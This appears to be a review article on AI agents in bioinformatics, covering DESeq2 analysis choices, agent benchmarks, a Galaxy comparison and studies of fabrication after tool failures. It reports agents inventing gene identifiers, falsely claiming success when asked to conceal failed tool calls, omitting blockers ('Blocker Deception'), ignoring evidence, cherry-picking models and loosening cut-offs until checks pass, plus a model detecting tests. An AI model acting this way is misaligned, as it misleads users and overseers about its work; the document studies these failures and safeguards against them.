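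Many experiments have only two or three samples per condition, which is too few to estimate α well for a single gene. DESeq2 therefore also uses the α values of genes with similar activity. It then estimates each gene's fold change (the ratio of its activity in the two conditions) and pulls unreliable estimates towards no change. Love and colleagues tested this adjustment by splitting a set of mouse samples in half and listing the 100 genes with the largest fold changes in each half. The two lists shared 21 genes without the adjustment and 81 with it.

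Finally, DESeq2 calculates a p-value for each gene and corrects it for the number of genes tested. If an experiment tests 20,000 genes and none really differs, about 1,000 will still have a p-value below 0.05. The correction lets the user limit the expected share of false positives in the final list, for example to 10%.

The language model still makes several decisions around this calculation:

| Decision | What can go wrong |
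|---|---|
| Which table to load | DESeq2 needs raw counts, and adjusting already adjusted values distorts the result |
| Which factors to include | Differences between donors or laboratory batches look like effects of the treatment |
| Which condition is the baseline | Every increase in activity becomes a decrease |
| Which p-values to use | Uncorrected p-values let in many false positives |
| Which cut-offs to apply | The list includes too many genes or too few |

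All of these can be silent errors, and people make them too. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) reports that the people who prepared the answer key for BixBench, a set of data analysis questions, had in some cases run DESeq2 on data that was already normalized.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes a test case in which a laboratory processed its samples in batches. If each batch contains both treated and untreated samples, the agent should include the batch in the statistical model. In one version of the case, leaving it out adds at least ten genes to the list of results. If one batch holds all the treated samples and the other all the untreated ones, no program can separate the effect of the treatment from that of the batch, but an agent that ignores the batch would still get a list of genes with p-values.

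Even reasonable analytical choices can lead to opposite conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but told them to hold opposing beliefs. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. When asked whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index, agents told to believe in the effect reported larger effects than those told to be sceptical. On a question about immigration and support for welfare, the two sides disagreed even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

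A second AI model reviewed summaries of the 160 reported analyses and found no major error in 137. The summaries did not show the 99 statistical models that each agent had left out. If 100 tests were independent and no effect existed, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be over 99%. Tests run on the same data are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but a reader who sees only the chosen analysis cannot estimate it.

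### Ten pipelines and a grader that counts steps

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten analyses that run from data files to a final table. In one, the agent compares gene activity in a yeast growing as free-floating cells and as a biofilm. Others include finding the mutation behind a simulated case of cystic fibrosis and identifying viruses in a sick dolphin. Every task had to run in under four hours with 48 GB of memory, which ruled out many analyses of large genomes.

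In Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps, Gemini 3 Pro 96.6%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 92.5% each. The best open model, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 68.0% in another program, OpenCode, so the software that runs a model can matter as much as the model.

An agent could complete a pipeline and still get wrong answers. The grader, GPT-5.1, received the expected result, the agent's final table and a list of the files the agent created, but not the contents of the intermediate files. Its instructions were to "Prioritize evaluation of the pipeline completion over the correctness of the results." It counted a step as complete if the expected files were there. An agent that matched reads to the wrong genome could produce the same kinds of file as one that used the right genome.

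This approach makes sense because two sound pipelines can use different programs and give somewhat different results, and only four of the ten tasks have an answer that a grader can simply mark right or wrong. The grader also recorded whether the final results matched the expected ones, but Fa and colleagues report completion as their main measure. In their conference slides, they call completion "necessary but insufficient for real-world readiness".

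### Running the same analysis again

Fa and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.2 gave the same results each time. They ran most tasks four times and compared the reported items, such as genes or pathways, using the Jaccard index:

overlap = (items in both lists) / (items in at least one of the lists)

The reported average overlap is 0.43. Two lists of 100 items with that overlap would share about 60. The average seems to count one task as zero because it was run only once. The other nine tasks average 0.48.

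For numbers such as p-values and abundances, the correlation between runs averaged 0.73 across six tasks. A correlation of 1 means that the values rise and fall together perfectly. This measure includes only items that appeared in every run, so it can be high even when the lists have little in common.

Both measures varied widely between tasks. On the yeast task, which uses DESeq2, the overlap was 0.98 and the correlation nearly 1. When the agent had to find pathways shared by three mouse models of Alzheimer's disease, the overlap was 0.16 and the correlation 0.22. The lowest overlaps, on bacterial mutations and gene clusters, were almost zero. The gene-cluster overlap may be low partly because the comparison matched written descriptions, and two runs could word the same function differently.

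Fa and colleagues suggest that small choices explain part of the variation. In the simplest task, which counts RNA molecules with the program Salmon, two runs used the basic settings, one kept duplicate sequences, and one corrected for two kinds of bias. But the counts from all four runs had a correlation of 1.000, so these choices made almost no difference there. The task used simulated reads, and the choices could matter more with real data.

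*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also reports that code written by language models gave different results, even between runs with the same settings. It recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents testing the same hypothesis chose different control variables, types of regression and ways of calculating standard errors. DESeq2 would give the same p-values for the same input and settings, so repeating an analysis mainly tests the decisions made before and after the calculation.

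### Corrupted files, decoys and padded prompts

Fa and colleagues then altered each task in three ways and ran each altered version once. In the first test, they damaged an input file, and the agent noticed the damage in seven of the ten tasks.

| Task | Damage | Noticed | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways in Alzheimer's mouse models | One table filled with constant, meaningless values | No | Continued the analysis |
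| Comparison of four bacterial genomes | 1,600 extra A's inserted at random | No | Processed the sequences as usual |
| Cystic fibrosis mutation | Sample information scrambled | No | Finished with a wrong result |
| Gene activity in yeast | About 90% of the letters made unreadable | Yes | Stopped early |
| Bacterial evolution, human variants, microbial communities | Same | Yes | Tried other analyses or downloaded other data |
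| RNA counts | Same | Yes | Continued until a program failed |
| Viruses in a dolphin | Same | Yes | Not reported |
| Gene activity in single cells | Every count changed to 777 | Yes | Stopped |

In the mouse task, the agent was supposed to report a p-value for each pathway in each of the three mouse models, but a missed file left one model's data with no information. A program can still calculate p-values from such data, and they look like all the others, so someone who reads only the final table can't tell that one column is meaningless.

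The score of seven out of ten probably overstates how well the agent would detect realistic damage. Six of the seven successes involved the same obvious fault, sequences made up mostly of the letter N, which stands for an unknown base. The three failures involved files that still looked normal to a program. The agent clearly stopped in only two of the seven tasks where it noticed the damage.

In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Cribbs reports a similar problem in FlowBench, a test Cribbs helped build. Some of its pipelines have faults that nobody can repair, such as an input file with missing data, so the agent should refuse to continue. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 75% of cases and never proposed an unsafe repair. In half the cases, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed repairs that let the pipeline finish on invalid data. Cribbs recommends checking files with ordinary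 code that the model cannot override. A program that measured the share of N's would have caught the damage in six of Fa and colleagues' tasks, and a check for identical values would have caught the table of 777s.

In the second test, Fa and colleagues added a decoy file that did not belong in the analysis. The agent used it in two of the ten tasks. In the comparison of bacterial genomes, it loaded every file with a certain ending and so included *E. coli*, which was not part of the study. In the task on microbial communities, it chose a database of viruses when it needed one of bacteria. In both cases, the agent ran suitable programs on the wrong data.

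The third test added between 800 and 1,900 words of relevant-sounding but unnecessary background to the prompt. Completion fell by an average of 28 percentage points. On three tasks, including the yeast analysis, it dropped from 100% to zero because the agent kept restating the task and then gave up. Completion rose by 75 points on the bacterial evolution task, without which the average fall would be 39 points. Each task was run only once, so a single early exit can change the average by ten points, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. An agent that gives up is less likely to mislead anyone than one that finishes with the wrong file.

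### Galaxy's tools compared with custom code

Ready-made tools might help if agents make mistakes when they assemble a pipeline. Galaxy is an open platform that offers thousands of bioinformatics programs through one interface. *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy* (Qiu, Lyra and Goecks, September 2026) compared agents that used these tools with agents that wrote their own code. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) on 160 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times with each approach, for a total of 3,840 runs. The score depended on the correct answer, unlike the main measure in BioAgent Bench.

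| Set of tasks | Number of tasks | Accuracy with Galaxy | Accuracy with custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% |

The averages, weighted by the number of tasks, are 87.9% with Galaxy and 87.4% with custom code, a difference of about one task in 160. The largest gap is on WorkflowBench, where it is about four of the 120 runs on each side. Qiu and colleagues work on Galaxy and built WorkflowBench from Galaxy workflows, so it may favour the platform.

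Both groups of agents could use established tools, so this result is not strong evidence against the claim that such tools make answers more reliable. An agent relies on DESeq2 for the statistics whether it calls the program from a script or selects it in Galaxy. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* (2026) introduced CompBioBench, in which agents start with almost no software and fetch the programs and data they need. The agents writing code for Qiu and colleagues therefore probably used many of the same established programs as the Galaxy agents.

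Agents in the Galaxy group also wrote code, creating their own small tools in about 30% to 40% of tasks because Galaxy's were not sufficient. The comparison therefore tests two ways of accessing and combining programs, and does not measure how accurate the models would be without any. The gains in VirBench were much larger, partly because its purpose-built retrieval tool supplied filters that NCBI's API lacked.

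Better models may also have reduced the need for special tools. Phylo, which sells a biology agent called Biomni Lab, selected and corrected the questions in BixBench-Verified-50. In February 2026, Biomni Lab scored 88.7% on them, while general agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.3% and 65.3%. By September, the newer models in Qiu and colleagues' test averaged 87.2% with custom code. Some of the improvement could come from differences in the software used in the tests, or from models having seen the questions in training, since Phylo had published them.

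Galaxy can still make an answer easier to check, because a scientist can inspect and change the steps an agent took. Qiu and colleagues consider this an important benefit, but their accuracy scores do not measure it. They found that wrong answers usually came from both missing biological knowledge and technical mistakes. For example, when agents had to find the odd one out among ten sequence files, most failed to identify a useful analysis, a problem that a larger choice of tools does not solve.

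Telling the agent which tools to use may help more. In FlowBench, most models planned a valid pipeline nearly every time if the prompt named the programs. When the prompt gave only the biological goal, each of the 23 models succeeded on 44% to 57% of prompts. FlowBench accepts only pipelines that its makers approved in advance, so some of the rejected plans may have been reasonable.

### Following instructions in longer analyses

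Agents can still get larger projects wrong when the prompt names the method. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to repeat the analyses in 20 published studies from the raw data, using tools, settings and filters specified in the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also in the Galaxy comparison, did best but reproduced only 48% of the result files closely enough to keep their main biological meaning. Averaged over all 13 models, the success rate was 44% for results two steps from the raw data and 24% for those three or more steps away. Some failures had simpler causes, such as very large datasets or a wrongly formatted file.

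*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) split 97 studies into 662 smaller requests, which agents received one at a time. Average scores for 12 models ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 out of 1. Agents did worse on requests that depended on their earlier answers.

Many of the errors were in the decisions surrounding a statistical test. Some agents used uncorrected p-values and reported several times more genes than they should have. Others added unrequested cut-offs, or tested only a list of genes they had written themselves, so they could not find any others. For most models, the most common problem was returning far too many or far too few results. Another AI model classified these errors, and the researchers did not check its judgements against those of human experts.

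When the software flagged failed answers and let agents try again, average scores rose by 0.09 to 0.13. Shaked and Nagisetty treat this gain as an upper limit on the benefit of feedback, because an agent can keep loosening a cut-off until its list passes, without correcting the analysis.

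## Invented identifiers and ignored results when tools are available

An agent can run a suitable program but pick the wrong cut-off. It can also skip the program and give a result from memory, or run it and report something the output does not support.

### Gene identifiers that nobody looked up

In a 2026 newsletter, *Claude invented my gene IDs*, Tommy Tang, a director of bioinformatics, described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to highlight certain genes on a volcano plot. Tang supplied gene symbols, but the data listed genes by Ensembl identifier ("ENSG" followed by 11 digits for human genes), so the agent had to convert the symbols. It made up identifiers in the right format and gave no error or warning, although it can run programs and could have looked up the real ones or reported that it had no way to.

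Tang noticed through a check against a mapping table, which pairs each symbol with its identifier. A positive control, a gene that Tang knew to be more active in this experiment, was also in the wrong place on the plot.

The misplaced control suggests that at least one made-up identifier belonged to a different real gene, because a script that searches for an identifier missing from the data would normally highlight nothing. The identifiers of the 63,677 genes in the airway data from the DESeq2 example contain numbers up to about 273,000, so a random number in that range has a nearly one in four chance of belonging to one of them. Checking the format is therefore useless, and a lookup has to confirm that the identifier belongs to the intended gene, not just that it exists.

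One anecdote can show that this failure happens even when the agent could have run a lookup, but not how often it happens. Tang does not mention which model Claude Code was running, how many genes were on the list or how many earlier conversions had gone well. Users also don't write about wrong plots that look right, because they don't notice the error.

*PRAXIS* (2026) comes closer to counting identifier errors, though for a model working without tools. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 80 structured case files on drugs, proteins, gene editing and other topics from memory, and software then checked the identifiers against public databases. The drug files contained 13 errors, mostly compounds paired with the wrong database entry. Identifiers for genes, proteins and data sets were more accurate in this sample.

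A made-up identifier does more damage as an argument in a tool call. In a factory example from *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked an agent running on Qwen3-32B about faults at a bonding station. The agent queried the database with a station identifier it had invented, got zero rows, and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later experiment with tools that accepted any text as an identifier, the model made up 43% of the identifier values across 72 calls. An invented gene identifier sent to a variant database could just as easily produce a report that the gene has no known variants, and the log would contain a real call and a real but empty reply.

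Agents also replace standard resources with their own methods. Shaked and Nagisetty include this in one of their error categories for OmicsBench and give keyword matching as an example. An agent that needs the members of a pathway might search gene names for a likely word instead of using a database that lists them. Telling an agent which tool to use does not always prevent this, and some agents in VirBench ignored the instruction to use gget virus.

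In *PEN-STACK*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) provide the best biological measurement of how tools affect fabrication. They built 22 tools for planning where and how to insert a gene into the human genome. Each of 40 test plans required six values that only a calculation or a database could supply, such as a safety score for the insertion site and the expected number of insertions elsewhere. They counted a value as fabricated if the model stated it as fact and no tool call had produced it, even if the value was correct.

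| Condition | Two larger models | Model with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, plain prompt | Between 97.1% and 100% fabricated across all three models | Same range |
| No tools, instruction not to fabricate | 0 of 240 fabricated by each | 5 of 240 fabricated |
| Tools available | None fabricated; 81% and 84% of values obtained | None fabricated; 27% of values obtained |

With the tools, the smallest model failed to obtain nearly three quarters of the values, but it left them out rather than inventing them, so a user can see what is missing and act on it.

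The researchers argue that prompting cannot guarantee that a model won't fabricate, because zero fabrications in 240 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%. The same margin applies to their result of zero fabrications with tools. Any stronger assurance has to come from the software, which attaches a source to every value it returns and answers "unknown" when a question is out of scope.

### Results that an agent collected and did not use

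Calling a tool doesn't help if the agent ignores the output. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied this in eight domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one, the agent had to identify metals dissolved in water by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids. In others, it simulated materials, operated an atomic force microscope or worked out a hidden electrical circuit. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times, each in two kinds of agent software.

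They then examined a sample of runs in which the agent wrote out its reasoning. There were 619 of these, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each run as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked the steps that depended on each other. The researchers searched these networks for patterns:

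| Pattern | What counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | The agent gets a result and continues without using it | 68% |
| Untested claim | The agent states a hypothesis but designs no test of it | 53% |
| Revision after refutation | Contrary evidence leads the agent to change its mind | 26% |
| Several lines of evidence | Independent tests bear on the same hypothesis | 7% |

Science News describes the 53% as claims without any supporting evidence. The paper's definition is a little milder, since it can include hypotheses that an agent based on earlier evidence but didn't test.

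The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent ignored at least one result, not the share of results ignored. If a typical run collected ten results, and the agent ignored each with the same independent probability, ignoring about one in nine would produce that figure.

An ignored result does not always lead to a wrong answer. The rate of ignored results was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a well-defined procedure, but the best agents came close to full marks on the more guided versions of some of those tasks, so some of the unused output was probably unimportant. The rate was lower, at 60%, in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, but the consequences there look worse. Even the best agent scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two of these tasks, identifying dissolved metals and working out a molecule's structure from spectra. The 26% figure needs similar care because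 it is a share of all runs, and an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise.

The labels seem sound. On 25 runs, Claude's labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

None of the eight domains involves DNA or proteins, so the percentages do not apply to bioinformatics. A single BLAST search most resembles the tasks with a fixed procedure, and its output usually contains most of the answer. Working out what a protein does from several searches that disagree is closer to identifying the dissolved metals, and there an agent that sticks to its first idea could do real harm. Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI systems are best suited to well-defined tasks "where we know exactly what we want", a description that fits looking up a sequence.

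Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that better agent software cannot fix these problems. In their statistical model, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the choice of agent software. But they compared only two basic loops, neither of which checks the final answer against the tool output, so their result is not evidence against such checks.

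### What models report when a tool fails

Other researchers have run tests with deliberately broken tools. Most of these tests use business records and ordinary files, but the same faults occur in biological databases.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that never returned a usable value. The questions asked for exact facts from fictional systems, such as an account balance or a patient's haemoglobin level, so the model could not know the answer. Under a prompt telling it to base its answer on the returned value, the model gave a false report in 14.1% of 688 cases. If the tool returned an error status, the rate was zero. If the tool returned the status "ok" with an unusable value, the rate depended on what was in the reply:

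| What the tool returned with the status "ok" | False reports |
|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | 23.3% |
| An outdated record | 18.6% |
| A record without the requested field | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The highest figure may overstate the problem, because the researchers also counted answers that simply repeated the unusable content. A reply that a balance is "[REDACTED]" would mislead few people. Reporting missing data as "none" is more serious, and it is the more likely mistake after an empty sequence search.

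Even a visible error can lead to a false report if the user pushes for an answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 requests, each with a record of a failed tool call. With an ordinary prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies. In the first three models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, these claims came almost entirely from requests to conceal the failure and requests that forced a choice between options, which produced false success 85% of the time. Neutral and urgent requests produced almost none, which fits Sethi and colleagues' result for visible errors. A biologist who responds to a failed BLAST search with "just tell me, mouse or rat?" therefore invites an invented answer. Each kind of request involved different tasks, though, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

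Partial data are harder to handle. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server. The agents could retry or find another route. In 17.3% of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned partial data and 15.3% when the system refused access to a file. In one run, the agent received half of a table, added it up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the correct figure was 48,750.

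The researchers confirmed the cause by changing only the content of the faulty reply. The agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was empty and 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal. The agents rarely investigated. In 91% of runs where the data came back partial or malformed, they repeated the faulty call at most once.

This looks inconsistent with the 3.5% that Sethi and colleagues found for replies that were cut off. But in their test, the cut removed the one value the user wanted, so the gap was obvious. When a table is cut in half, the agent can still compute a total, so the missing rows are easy to overlook. Missing entries in a list of BLAST hits or virus records are just as easy to overlook. Singh and colleagues found a biological example in EMDB, an archive of maps from electron microscopes. Its API capped the number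 of results, and the agent presented the capped list as complete. Misreadings by the agent itself were less common in their audit, which recorded only five.

Newer models can also fail to report what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. In bioinformatics, the missing file might be a reference genome. An agent could use an older version without saying so, which would shift the positions in its results.

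It is unclear how well such tests predict everyday behaviour. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz therefore expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

### Instructions, required fields and checks by code

Several of these studies also tested ways to prevent false reports. The rates are not comparable between studies because the tasks and definitions differ, but each pair of rates shows the effect of one change.

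| Change | Study | False answers before | False answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to fabricate | Mahaboob Ali and colleagues | 97.1–100% | 0–2.1% |
| Instruction to disclose the failure | Zhu and colleagues | 22.8% | 9.3% |
| Instruction to report missing data and invent nothing | Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Required line giving the status of the retrieval | Sethi and colleagues | 14.1% | 0.9% |
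| Required fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action | Zhu and colleagues | 22.8% | 0.8% |
| Second model and code that check the run | Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Plain instructions helped every time, but by very different amounts. The required fields worked better in the one study that tested both. Sethi and colleagues' version is a single sentence telling the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before it answers. Of the 688 replies, 92 improved and one got worse. A program can also read the line and stop a report marked as failed.

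A cautious format could lead a model to wrongly report failure after a successful search. Zhu and colleagues tested only failed calls, so they could not measure how often this would happen.

A status line is also unlikely to help much if the model has not noticed that data are missing, since it would presumably write "OK". In Kaynar and colleagues' test, the honesty instruction did not help with partial data, where false answers went from 38% to 40%. Written reasoning did help, as removing it raised false answers from 17.3% to 25.6% overall. In Kraishan's results, however, models that reasoned at length noticed fewer altered tool results, so more reasoning is not a dependable safeguard.

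Code can compare an answer with what the tools returned. In Kaynar and colleagues' system, a program recalculates simple totals and rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output. A second model checks for other problems once an error has appeared. An early version asked a model whether the answer was made up, and rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. With the checks in code, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs. In GeneAgent's checks, by contrast, GPT-4 gives the verdict.

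For a sequence search, the same method would catch a species name or an E-value that BLAST never returned, but not missing hits. On partial data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half a table matches that half. Record counts are the better check for missing data, as with VirBench's partial downloads.

Identifiers should have a separate check because ordinary code can do it exactly. Tang recommends looking them up with the R packages biomaRt or AnnotationDbi, or in the annotation file used in the analysis. The program should look up every identifier and compare the gene it finds with the gene the user named. There is good evidence for this safeguard against nonexistent identifiers. The models tested by Born and colleagues almost stopped inventing clinical codes once they had to choose from retrieved ones, although they still chose many wrong codes.

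Logs and raw output show whether the model called a tool and what the tool returned. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues could count fabricated values mechanically because they had a record of every call. A person can do something similar by reading the agent's script, as Tang now does line by line. A list of identifiers typed directly into the script, with no lookup before it, is a warning sign. But none of these studies measured whether users who can see the logs catch more errors, and many users will not open them.

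Controls with known answers have the weakest evidence, since only Tang's case supports them here, but they can expose a mistake without anyone reading the code. Using more controls makes this more likely. If an agent gets 10% of identifiers wrong at random, one control gene reveals the problem 10% of the time and five reveal it 41% of the time. A famous gene is a poor choice because a model is more likely to recall its identifier correctly while inventing those of other genes on the list.

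A BLAST workflow can use controls too. The user adds a sequence from a known but little-studied species and checks that the agent names that species. The user also adds 200 letters of DNA in random order, which should have no convincing match. If the agent names a species for the random sequence, it has either treated a chance match as real or not read the output.
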